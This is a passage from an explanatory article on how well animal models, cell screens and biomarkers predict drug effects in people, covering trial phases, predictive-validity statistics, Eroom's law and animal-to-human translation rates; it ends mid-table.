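# How Well Animal Models, Organoids and Other Proxies Predict What Treatments Do in People

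## What are proxies in medical research, and could they replace slow experiments?

A new medicine is worth having if it improves how people feel, how well they function or how long they live, but these outcomes are slow to observe. In a trial of a drug to prevent strokes, researchers have to wait for strokes to happen, and most participants will go years without one. So researchers start with proxies, which are things they measure in place of the human outcome because doing so is faster, cheaper or safer. For example, they might test whether a molecule blocks a protein in a dish or lowers blood pressure in a rat. Mice, cell cultures, organoids (small three-dimensional tissues grown from human cells), blood tests, inherited genetic variants and computer models all serve as proxies.

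Most drugs that look good on proxies fail in people. Knowing how often this happens, and why, can help researchers decide which proxies to trust. It can also help them consider the more speculative question of whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could use proxies so well that medicine would seldom need slow experiments.

### One drug, from target to approval

Suppose researchers want to develop a drug that lowers blood pressure to prevent strokes and heart attacks. They begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug will alter. According to *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, researchers pick a target using genetic or biochemical evidence that links it to the disease, then validate it by confirming that it takes part in the disease and that altering it will have a therapeutic effect. In this example, the target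 is an enzyme that narrows blood vessels. The enzyme is already a proxy for the disease, because nobody has yet blocked it in a patient.

Chemists next look for a molecule that acts on the enzyme, often by automatically testing a large library of compounds. Very few are active. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* cites one screen against an opioid receptor in which 51 of 284,220 compounds, or 0.018%, were active. The chemists then modify the few "hits" so that they bind more tightly, avoid acting on other proteins, dissolve better and last longer in the body. They measure activity in a dish as a proxy for activity in a living person.

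Researchers test the best compound in cultured human cells or organoids, and then in rats with high blood pressure, to see whether it has the effect they want and whether it is toxic. The rat stands in for the whole human body, with its liver, kidneys and circulation. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who now runs the AI company Anthropic, gives rough times for this work in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Many laboratory protocols take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and experiments on people often take years, or decades when the outcome is a distant one. A whole programme involves many such experiments in sequence. Among nine US start-ups that brought a biological drug to approval, the median time from first financing to first human trial was 5.1 years, though the spread was very wide, according to *Research and development investments for biologics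 independently developed by US biotechnology startups*.

Before testing the drug in people, its developer (the "sponsor") must apply to a regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to review the animal and toxicity data, the manufacturing details and the trial plan. Human testing then runs through three phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives the typical size and length of each.

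Phase I enrols 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, for several months. Researchers measure how the body handles the drug, how much of it people tolerate and what side effects appear at once. Here a healthy volunteer on a short course stands in for a sick person on a long one. (Cancer drugs are an exception: their phase I participants have the cancer in question.)

Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients for anything from several months to two years. *Trained Immunity* divides it into phase IIa, which usually looks for a first sign that the drug works in patients, and phase IIb, which settles the dose. For the invented drug, too few strokes would occur in a trial of this size to show whether the drug prevents them, so researchers would measure the fall in blood pressure as a proxy for the strokes it may prevent.

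A phase III trial enrols 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years and compares the drug with a placebo, an existing treatment or both. Patients are normally assigned to treatments at random, rather than by their own or their doctor's choice. This makes the groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including traits that nobody recorded. If the patients given the drug then have clearly fewer strokes, the drug is the likely reason. This is the slow experiment that proxies might replace. It is also a proxy in a weaker sense, because a few thousand selected patients over a few years represent everyone who may later take the drug for decades. Monitoring therefore continues after approval, in what the FDA calls phase IV.

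Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, 47% of drugs passed phase I, 28% passed phase II, 55% passed phase III, and 92% of those submitted for approval received it. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 6.7% of drugs entering phase I were approved. The FDA's guide gives different rates for the three phases (about 70%, 33% and 25–30%), but they also multiply to 6 or 7%. In both sources, roughly seven in ten drugs that enter phase II fail there, in the first serious test of whether they work in patients. Those drugs had all done well enough in cells and animals for someone to pay for human trials. Some of the failures will be commercial decisions, so the failure rate is only a rough guide to how often the earlier proxies gave wrong predictions.

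### Biomarkers and endpoints

The standard definitions of "biomarker" and "clinical endpoint" come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health. A biomarker is a defined characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Examples include blood pressure, the level of a protein and the size of a tumour on a scan. By definition, a biomarker does not record how a person feels, functions or survives. An outcome that does, such as a stroke, pain or death, is a clinical endpoint when a trial uses it to judge a treatment.

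A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that a trial uses in place of the clinical endpoint. If the sponsor of the invented drug measured only blood pressure in its phase III trial and inferred from it that the drug prevents strokes, blood pressure would be a surrogate endpoint. EUPATI's *Surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry for patients, uses the same example and points out that blood pressure in itself might not matter to a patient.

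The working group sorts surrogates by the strength of their evidence. A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data to be validated. It can support accelerated approval, a US route for serious diseases under which sponsors have had to run confirmatory trials afterwards. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation.

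### How to read a test's score

Drug companies use each proxy to filter candidate drugs, and it is easy to misjudge how well a proxy does this. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidates, of which 50 would help people. That is a base rate of 5%, close to the share of phase I drugs that win approval. The company tests all 1,000 in animals and then all 1,000 in people, which never happens in practice.

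| | Would help people | Would not help people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the animal test | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Fails the animal test | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of good drugs that the test passes, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of bad drugs that it rejects, here 760 of 950, or 80%. Even with both at 80%, only 40 of the 230 drugs that passed are good, or 17%. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it is what a company holding those 230 drugs wants to know. About five in six of them will fail in people, because bad drugs far outnumbered good ones at the start.

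If the base rate were instead 50%, with 500 of the 1,000 drugs good, the same test would pass 400 good drugs and 100 bad ones, and its positive predictive value would be 80%. The same test can therefore do well on one collection of drugs and badly on another.

Concordance, the share of cases where the proxy and the human result agree, can overstate a test's value even more. It is 80% in the table. A rule that rejected every drug without testing it would never find a medicine, but it would agree with the human result in 950 of 1,000 cases, a concordance of 95%.

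In practice, nobody goes on to try the 10 good drugs that failed the animal test in people, so a company can only guess at its false negatives, although it can count its false positives. A second test helps only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the first. If the 230 drugs that passed took another test with the same 80% scores and unrelated errors, 32 good drugs and 38 bad ones would pass, raising the positive predictive value to 46%. If the second test made mistakes on exactly the same drugs as the first, it would pass the same 230 and add no information.

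Real proxies mostly give drugs graded scores. Researchers often summarize a proxy's quality by its predictive validity, the correlation between its scores and how useful the drugs are in people.

### The argument for doing without slow experiments

The case for replacing slow experiments with proxies can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Slow experiments, above all those that wait for outcomes in people, set the pace of medicine.
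2. Faster stand-ins for those experiments exist, or someone can build them.
3. A capable enough agent, human or artificial, can choose, combine or build stand-ins so that their verdict matches that of the slow experiment.
4. So slow experiments become rarely necessary.

In the table's terms, "matches" means that the agent's shortlist contains few bad drugs and leaves out few good ones.

Amodei's essay is the best-known discussion of how far advanced AI could speed up medicine, and it contains arguments for both sides. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He frames this as a question about the "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with the returns to labour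 or land in economics.

He gives several reasons why slow experiments may be hard to replace. Cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", he writes, and it may be impossible to shorten the experiments on them. Many experiments must also be done in sequence, because each one builds on the last. More intelligence doesn't help when data are missing; he gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. For these reasons he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in one year. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, with some unavoidable delay because researchers need to iterate a minimum number of times to learn "things that can't be deduced logically".

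The same essay also provides the main support for the proxy argument. Amodei argues that AI may eventually find ways around limits that are hard in the short run. It might develop methods for learning in a dish what now takes live animals, or choose experiments better, so that a second round can go straight to the key questions. It might also produce animal and cell models, "or even simulations", that predict more accurately what will happen in people, which would reduce the number of attempts needed in clinical trials. He thinks this matters most for drugs against ageing, which takes decades. There, he guesses, the most important need may be biomarkers of ageing that are reliable and "non-Goodhart-able", meaning that they keep tracking ageing even when researchers select treatments for their effect on the biomarker.

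Amodei therefore treats better models as an optimistic possibility, and his forecast does not depend on them. He allows about a year for trials and approval of a drug that works really well, with many drugs going through the process in parallel. He concedes in a footnote that if AI did double the human lifespan within the decade, people might not know it yet.

Readers on the forum LessWrong argued for the stronger version. One commenter under Amodei's essay asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks, when AI might put far more intellectual labour into them than civilisation has put into any topic. Another objected that Amodei assumes AIs only slightly smarter than the best humans and gives no reason why progress would stop there. Both comments place the burden of proof on whoever says that a given delay is permanent, and neither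 names a proxy that could replace slow experiments.

### What evidence would count

Slow experiments seem to explain only part of the time clinical development takes. The median was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. The FDA's typical lengths for the three phases add up to less than seven years, even at their upper ends. Regulators do not account for most of the gap, since *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites figures for 2011 to 2020 that put the regulatory process at 1.3 years out of 10.5. Some of the rest is recruitment and idle time. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* found that the intervals between trials had grown by three months. Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the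 Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that enrolment had lengthened from 14.9 to 16.3 months in a year, and argued that execution now limits productivity more than science does. IQVIA has a commercial interest in that view because it sells help with execution, but the figures suggest that better management could save time without any proxy.

The pandemic gives an idea of how much reorganisation can speed up trials. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* found that the treatments it examined took between 92 and 1,154 days from the declaration of the international emergency to emergency authorisation. But COVID-19 is a favourable case because patients recover or die within weeks, and no reorganisation would make a dementia-prevention trial that quick. Amodei adds that trials are also large and slow partly because most drugs have small effects, which take many patients to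 detect. A disease-by-disease breakdown of the time spent waiting for outcomes and the time spent on everything else would settle the question.

Researchers already have faster proxies to measure, and some save years. According to figures in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs with accelerated approval complete clinical development about three years sooner. Whether the quick measurement tracks the slow outcome is still an open question. The useful evidence is a record that compares what a proxy predicted for many drugs with what those drugs later did in people, including the failures. Such records exist for some animal tests and surrogate endpoints, but they are much harder to assemble for outcomes that take decades.

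The best evidence for the claim about a capable agent would be predictions it commits to before the results of the human trial are known. Explanations of old results are weaker evidence, because anyone who knows the answer can find a proxy that would have worked. It would also help to know why past proxies misled researchers. If researchers misread the data they had, an agent could make better predictions from the same mice, but if the mice never provided the necessary information, the agent would have to build a new proxy. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, give an example where the information exists and one where it doesn't in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). Laboratory analysis of a biosimilar, a near copy of an approved biological drug, can be so detailed that a trial in patients sometimes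 adds little. For a drug against an Alzheimer's mechanism that nobody has tested in people, they hold that no algorithm's confidence can replace a trial. They also want regulators to check any model that supports an approval against patients' outcomes, not just against other models.

Researchers have to run slow experiments to find out whether a proxy can be trusted, so how rare those experiments could become depends on how many treatments each validation covers. If one set of long trials were enough to validate a proxy for the next hundred drugs, slow experiments could become rare. But if each new target or type of drug needed its own long trial to validate the proxy, they would stay about as common as they are now.

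## How much does a small gain in predictive validity matter?

Predictive validity can be measured as a correlation, which is 0 for a worthless proxy and 1 for a perfect one. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) argued that biologists should care whether a proxy's value is 0.5 or 0.6, though few would care much. In their model of drug research, a gain of 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times as many drugs.

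### The model

Every candidate drug has a true usefulness in people, Y, which nobody knows in advance, and a score on the proxy, X. Across all candidates, X and Y have a correlation of r, which is the proxy's predictive validity. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a drug that scores 2 is two standard deviations above average on the proxy. A drug counts as good if Y is above a threshold *b*, and the company advances it if X is above a threshold *a*. The positive predictive value is then

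P(Y > *b* and X > *a*) / P(X > *a*)

Suppose that 1% of candidates are good and that the company advances the 1% with the highest scores, which puts both thresholds at 2.33. If r is 0, the company is picking drugs at random, and 1% of those it advances will be good. That share rises to about 9% at r = 0.4, 13% at r = 0.5 and 19% at r = 0.6. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the company almost 50% more good drugs from the same number of human trials. To reach 19% with r = 0.5, it would have to advance only the top 0.25%, which means testing four times as many candidates for each one it advances.

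A small gain in predictive validity matters more when good drugs are rarer and the company searches through more candidates. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, give an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company picks the top-scoring one in 10,000. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the positive predictive value, from 5% to 10%. With r still at 0.4, the company would need about 40 times as many candidates to reach 10%.

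The reason is easier to see if the company instead tests n candidates and picks the one with the highest score. On average, a drug's usefulness is r times its score, so the chosen drug's expected usefulness is r times the expected top score among n candidates.

| Candidates tested | Expected top score | Usefulness at r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
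| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

At r = 0.4, the best of a million candidate drugs has an expected usefulness of 0.4 × 4.86, or 1.94. At r = 0.6, the best of a thousand has the same expected usefulness (0.6 × 3.24). If a thousand drugs are being tested, raising r from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore increases expected usefulness as much as testing a thousand times as many.

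### Searching harder with the same proxy

An AI that designs and tests drugs much faster than people do but relies on the same proxies increases n without changing r. The expected top score grows slowly with n, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. Going from a thousand candidates to a billion raises it from 3.24 to about 6.1, so testing a million times as many candidates doesn't quite double the usefulness of the winner. Doubling r would double it with the original thousand. Faster testing still helps, especially with a good proxy, because the same increase in n adds four times as much usefulness at r = 0.8 as at r = 0.2.

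Screening more candidates also makes the top score overstate usefulness by more. At r = 0.4, the best of a thousand candidates scores 3.24 but has an expected usefulness of 1.3, which is 1.9 lower. For the best of a million, the gap is 2.9. Someone who knows r can correct for this, but someone who treats the score as the expected usefulness becomes more overconfident as the number of candidates grows.

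In this model, testing more candidates never makes the choice worse, because r is the same at every score. Real proxies may well fail at the extremes. In an invented case, one candidate in 10,000 has a quirk that gives it a score of 6 although it is no more useful than average. (In a screen for compounds that kill bacteria, a general poison would score very well.) For all the other candidates, r is 0.6. A company that tests 100 candidates will probably not come across the quirk, and its winner has an expected usefulness of about 1.5. This peaks at about 1.8 with around 1,000 candidates. It falls to about 0.85 with 10,000, because the winner is then more likely than not to have the quirk, and to practically zero with a million.

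This danger is why Amodei wants biomarkers of ageing that are "non-Goodhart-able". It is probably greater for an agent that designs new molecules than for one that picks from a fixed library, because a designer can change its molecules to score better on the proxy. The agent could protect itself by stopping early or by checking its top candidates with a different kind of test, but only if it suspected a problem.

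Scannell and Bosley use a term from physics, "domain of validity", for the range of conditions within which a proxy predicts well. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a jumping flea and the orbits of Neptune's moons, but it fails for electrons, and physicists know not to use it there. Biologists seldom state such limits for their disease models. The general poison in the bacterial screen is outside the screen's domain of validity, but a researcher could not tell this from its score.

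Scannell co-wrote an article in Drug Target Review arguing that some early AI drug companies made this kind of mistake. They chose laboratory models that suited machine learning but represented human disease poorly, and so produced false positives faster. The article names no companies and gives no failure rates, so this is informed opinion rather than a finding.

A capable agent could also try to raise r, for example by combining proxies. Suppose two proxies each have a predictive validity of 0.4. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two scores has a predictive validity of 0.53. If the proxies have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average reaches only 0.42. Ten proxies with unrelated errors would reach about 0.8, but ten tests in mice are unlikely to have unrelated errors, because the differences between mice and people affect all of them. Scannell and Bosley also found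 that adding a second test can lower the positive predictive value if the second test closely tracks the first and predicts the human result badly.

Choosing proxies more carefully might also help. Scannell claims in Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* that companies mostly use whichever animal or cell model their contractor offers or their scientists learned as students. If he is right, companies could do better with existing models by choosing among them based on evidence. Scannell and colleagues point out that careless or biased decision makers can achieve much lower predictive validity than their information allows, though better judgement cannot raise that limit.

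### What happened in drug discovery

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every nine years. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell describes how he and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) with "Moore" spelled backwards. The tools of drug discovery became far cheaper over much of the same period. In a talk also called *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell says the cost of DNA sequencing fell 10-billion-fold and the cost of X-ray crystallography, which shows the shapes of proteins, fell about 10,000-fold.

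Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that falling predictive validity cancelled out these gains. They suggest that validity fell partly because researchers stop using good models once those models have led to good drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. Once the patents expired, cheap generic versions left companies little reason to look for more, and the models fell out of use. Models of Alzheimer's disease have not led to drugs that good, so researchers still have reason to use them. The average predictive validity of the models in use therefore falls, even if no single model gets worse.

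Their other reason is that companies replaced slow, predictive tests with fast, unpredictive ones. The main example is antibacterial drugs. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk at the German company Bayer tested a few hundred dyes in mice with bacterial infections and found the compound that led to Prontosil, the first widely useful antibacterial drug. His early success, a dye called KL-695, works only after the body converts it into its active form. It protected the mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, so a test on bacteria alone would have rejected it.

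By 1995, companies were instead using bacterial genomes to choose individual proteins, then screening for compounds that acted on them. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found nothing worth taking into trials. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens without finding a credible candidate. Scannell and colleagues think this was probably because compounds that stuck to the isolated protein often couldn't get into a living bacterium or stay there, and because the genes that bacteria need in a dish differ from those they need inside an animal.

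They calculate that the best of 200 compounds at r = 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million at r = 0.2. The formula above gives the same ranking, with an expected usefulness of about 2.2 against 1.1. But nobody has measured those values of r, which they assumed in order to show that the history could be explained this way. The two searches also differed in other ways, since the later companies wanted drugs against a broad range of bacteria and had stocked their libraries with the wrong sort of chemicals. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's chemicals were limited too, and that companies using methods like his found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s. The change of test is therefore a plausible main cause, but there is only weak evidence for the size of its effect.

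Hepatitis C is a better example, because a new proxy arrived while the disease stayed the same. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, another team built the "replicon", a shortened viral genome that copies itself reliably inside cultured cells. Researchers used replicons to optimise all the first classes of drugs that attack the virus directly, and these drugs now cure most patients.

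The replicon is less realistic than the whole virus because it lacks the proteins that form the virus's outer structure, so it can't be used to test drugs that stop the virus from entering cells. But it contained the biology needed to test drugs that stop the virus from copying itself, and it gave a clear signal where earlier cultures gave mostly noise. A simpler model can therefore predict better than a more lifelike one, as long as researchers use it within its domain of validity.

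Cancer researchers used models outside that domain. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute routinely tested compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and it later moved to 60 lines of human cancer cells. The tests were short and the cells divided quickly. According to Scannell and colleagues, the resulting drugs worked well in rare cancers that also grow quickly, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced cancer. Some blood cancers double in mass in one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts the response to these drugs, so they could have foreseen much of the failure.

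Newer drugs that target a single cancer-driving gene have a similar record. Imatinib usually works against chronic myelogenous leukaemia while one mutation drives the disease, but it stops working once the cancer becomes genetically varied. Most laboratory models lack that variety. In 2010, researchers gave mice tumours whose unstable chromosomes made them more genetically varied, and most of the benefit of switching off the driver gene disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the historical record because the researchers changed one feature of the model and the result changed.

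Some of the most productive research hardly used proxies. Scannell says in his talk that doctors arguably found every new class of antidepressant by observing its effects in people. Doctors have also found many new uses for approved drugs, although there are only about 1,500 approved compounds to try. A person with a disease is an excellent model of other people with it, so testing even a small number of candidates can be enough to find a treatment. From the 1950s to the 1970s, companies could move quickly from the laboratory to patients, under rules that would be unacceptable today. If Scannell is right about that period, its high productivity came partly from more and earlier experiments in people, which would count against the argument that good enough proxies could make such experiments rare.

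### Other explanations for the decline

Predictive validity is unlikely to explain all of Eroom's law. Even if every drug that entered human trials in 1950 had been approved, a fall to the recent success rate of 6.7% would have raised the cost per approval only about fifteenfold. The rest of the hundredfold increase has to come from higher spending on each drug that enters trials. Poor proxies may account for some of that spending, since they also waste money in the laboratory, but larger trials and stricter regulation must account for some of it too.

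Competition from old drugs is another strong candidate, and in his talk Scannell calls it the primary problem. He compares it to a music business in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles' songs, which everyone can download for free and nobody tires of. Generic drugs have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. In the model, this competition raises the threshold for a good drug without changing r. If the threshold rises from the best 1% of candidates to the best 0.1%, the positive predictive value at r = 0.5 falls from 13% to about 2%.

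Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that, for the large companies it tracks, the cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Deloitte attributes the rise to more complicated trial designs, harder recruitment and competition for the same patients, especially in cancer. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development also grew about fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. According to Scannell's essay, annual approvals only roughly doubled after 2010. Worse proxies could explain why approvals grew more slowly than the pipeline, and so could companies crowding into the same few ideas.

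The increase in approvals has been used as evidence for the model. Scannell attributes it partly to genetics, which has allowed researchers to build more predictive models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, against an average of 38 a year since 2007, and half of the 46 were for rare diseases. The share for rare diseases fits his account, but these drugs have fewer eligible patients, so the count of approvals overstates the recovery. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, still describes a five-decade decline in efficiency, with costs now above $3.5 billion per novel drug.

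Scannell and Bosley say the "low-hanging fruit" explanation, that earlier researchers found the easiest drugs, risks circularity because its supporters judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how hard it has been to find them. Scannell and Bosley's own hypothesis, that predictive validity fell, has the same weakness. They infer the fall mostly from the growing difficulty of finding drugs, and they have no independent measurements of r over time.

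### Why r is so hard to measure

Companies almost never try a proxy's rejects in people, so researchers have to estimate r from the drugs that passed, among which the correlation is weaker. If a proxy has an r of 0.6 across all candidates and a company tries only the top 1% in people, the correlation among those drugs will be about 0.23. A proxy that predicts well can therefore look almost useless in the clinical record. The samples are also small, and Scannell and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of drugs to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence.

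A single r can also hide differences between diseases. For the cancer cell lines, it would average a high value for fast-growing cancers with a low value for the rest, and a company working on colon cancer needs the low one. The normal distribution is also a simplification, and when Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different. Most new drugs offer small benefits and a few are enormously valuable, so how well a proxy ranks the very best candidates matters a great deal, and a correlation across all candidates is a poor measure of that. The general claim that quality can outweigh quantity is fairly safe, but the thousandfold figure depends on the normal distribution and isn't a forecast for any real proxy.

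Researchers can sometimes judge that r is high without measuring it. A faulty chloride channel in the cell membrane causes cystic fibrosis, so when the company Vertex found drugs that restored the channel in patients' own cells, it had good reason to expect them to work in patients, provided they weren't toxic. Where biologists understand the disease less well, Scannell and colleagues recommend that experts compare each model with a detailed checklist and estimate r as a number with a range around it. Current practice falls well short of that. They cite a review of 28 of the brochures that companies give to doctors who run phase I trials, in which fewer than a third tried to justify the choice of animal model. Scannell has a commercial interest here, since he sells consulting services to firms that market such models, and he wrote or co-wrote most of the work in favour of this theory.

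Predictive validity is easiest to measure for toxicity tests, because every drug has to go through them and many drugs have known effects in people. In his talk, Scannell shows a plot of results from what he considers the best cell-based test for liver damage available around 2017 against how dangerous the FDA judged each drug to be. The correlation was weak, and the cut-off he tried would have rejected quite a lot of fairly safe drugs and passed many very toxic ones.

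## How often do results in animals hold in people?

Companies give a drug to animals with an artificial version of a disease to see whether it works, and they give high doses of it to healthy animals to see what it damages. These are separate studies, and a species can predict benefit in people well but harm badly, or the reverse.

### Predicting benefit

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) give a widely cited estimate in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*. They collected 122 systematic reviews, covering 367 treatments and 54 diseases, and checked how far each treatment had progressed. Of the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old, 50% had reached a human study of some kind, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had won approval. They also reported an 86% "concordance" between positive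 results in animals and in people.

For each of 62 treatments with at least five animal studies, Ineichen and colleagues divided the share of human studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive. The pooled ratio was 0.86. This doesn't mean that animals and people agreed on 86% of treatments, which would be odd given how few treatments win approval. The biologist Lluís Montoliu misread the figure this way in Science Media Centre Spain's *Only 5% of therapies studied in animals are ever approved for use* (2024), describing it as agreement in 86% of cases. Suppose half the animal studies and all the human studies of one drug are positive, while all the animal studies and half the human studies of another are positive. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which pool to 1, or "100% concordance", although the animal studies misjudged both drugs.

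Ineichen and colleagues also set a low bar for counting a human study as positive. They relied on each study's stated conclusions, accepted any outcome and included small, uncontrolled studies. Across the 62 treatments, 79% of animal studies, 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials were positive. Using only the randomised trials would give a crude ratio of about 0.64.

Approval is much harder to achieve, and it depends on more than animal results. Half of the 281 treatments never reached a human study, so nobody knows whether their animal results would hold in people. Companies have little commercial reason to seek approval for some treatments, such as melatonin for stroke. Others may still be approved, since the median time from first animal study to approval was 10 years and the longest was 34.

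The overall approval rate also depends on which treatments were reviewed. Of the 281, 166 were for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and only 1% of those won approval, which implies a rate of about 10% for the rest. But researchers may be more likely to review fields where something has already worked, which would make the overall rate too high. And for 49 treatments, almost a third of those tested in people, the first human study came before the first animal study, so animal studies could not have predicted its result.

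Ineichen and colleagues think that many animal studies and early trials were badly designed, and that stricter trials then exposed their false positives. Sueur, who favours non-animal methods, disagrees in *The 5% Problem* (2026). He accepts that drugs miss approval for many reasons, but argues that poor design can't explain most of the gap between animal results and approvals, because more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects. This doesn't follow. If a treatment does little in people, an animal study that finds a small effect has predicted better than one that finds a large effect. However, *Can prospective systematic reviews of animal studies improve clinical translation?* (2020) supports Sueur on a related point. It found no evidence at the time that better animal studies agree more often with human results.

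Even with a single set of drugs, the success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rodents and rabbits, published between 1990 and 2010. One study in five led to a human trial. The researchers could classify the outcomes of 83 drugs:

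| Definition of success | Drugs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First drug of its kind approved for the injury tested | 3 of 83 | 4% |
| Any approval for the injury tested | 7 of 83 | 8% |
| Approval for any use | 36 of 83 | 43% |
| Approved for the injury tested, among drugs that were either approved for it or clearly failed | 7 of 22 | 32% |

The last row is closest to a positive predictive value, but it leaves out the drugs without a clear result. The 43% is weak evidence about the animal models, because 29 of those 36 drugs were approved for something other than the injury researchers had tested them on.

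### Why published rates run from 0 to 100%

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) found 121 publications that quantitatively compared results in animals and people. The reported rates at which animal results held in people ranged from 0 to 100%, with no clear difference between species or between tests of benefit and harm.

This does not mean that animal results are random. Some of the publications compared as few as five treatments, so extreme results were likely. The publications also used different measures, which can give different figures for the same data. In a 1962 comparison of toxic effects in rats, dogs and people, for example, predictions from the animals were right 74% of the time overall. Predictions that an effect would occur in people were right 68% of the time (the positive predictive value), and predictions that it would not were right 79%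 of the time (the negative predictive value).

Of the 121 publications, 77 were about how the body absorbs, distributes and removes drugs. How well animal results predicted human ones depended on the species and the measurement. In one comparison, absorption in monkeys accounted for 97% of the variation between drugs in people. In another, the share of a swallowed dose that reached the bloodstream in rats accounted for only 29%.

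Only 16 publications covered benefit or translation in general, and their results also varied widely. For five treatments for pancreatitis, 81% of animal studies were positive but only 7.7% of human studies were. For eight drugs for alcohol abuse, 45 of 49 animal studies (92%) and 56 of 76 human studies (74%) were positive. Leenaars and colleagues call the evidence as a whole inconclusive, partly because much of it is old and 81 of all the publications they reviewed had a high risk of bias from their funding.

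Researchers have no settled way to decide whether an animal result has held up in people. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* (2026) tested several statistical rules on simulated studies, where the true effects were known. When a treatment did nothing in animals but had a large effect in people, the result rarely counted as a successful translation under most of the rules, but it regularly did under two. One of the two pooled the animal and human results, so a strong human result could mask the lack of an effect in animals.

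### Predicting harm

The best-known study of harm is by Olson and colleagues (2000), who collected data from 12 drug companies on 150 compounds and 221 toxic effects in people. According to Leenaars and colleagues, 71% of these effects had also appeared in at least one animal species. The figure was 63% counting only non-rodents and 43% counting only rodents. In *Are animal models predictive for humans?* (2009), Shanks, Greek and Greek, critics of animal models, quote two defenders who took this as evidence of "significant predictive power".

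But the 71% measures only sensitivity, because Olson and colleagues started with toxic effects that had occurred in people and checked whether animals had shown them too. It doesn't measure false alarms, where a drug harms animals but not people, so an animal that suffered every toxic effect from every drug would have scored 100%. Testing a second species can only raise the sensitivity, because it gives researchers another chance to see each effect, but it also adds another chance of a false alarm.

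Monticello and colleagues (2017) counted both false positives and false negatives in an industry database of 182 drugs. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports their results as a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 84%, a positive predictive value of 43% and a negative predictive value of 86%. These figures are consistent with each other only if about 20% of the comparisons involved toxicity in people. For 1,000 comparisons, they imply roughly these counts:

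| | Toxic in people | Not toxic in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
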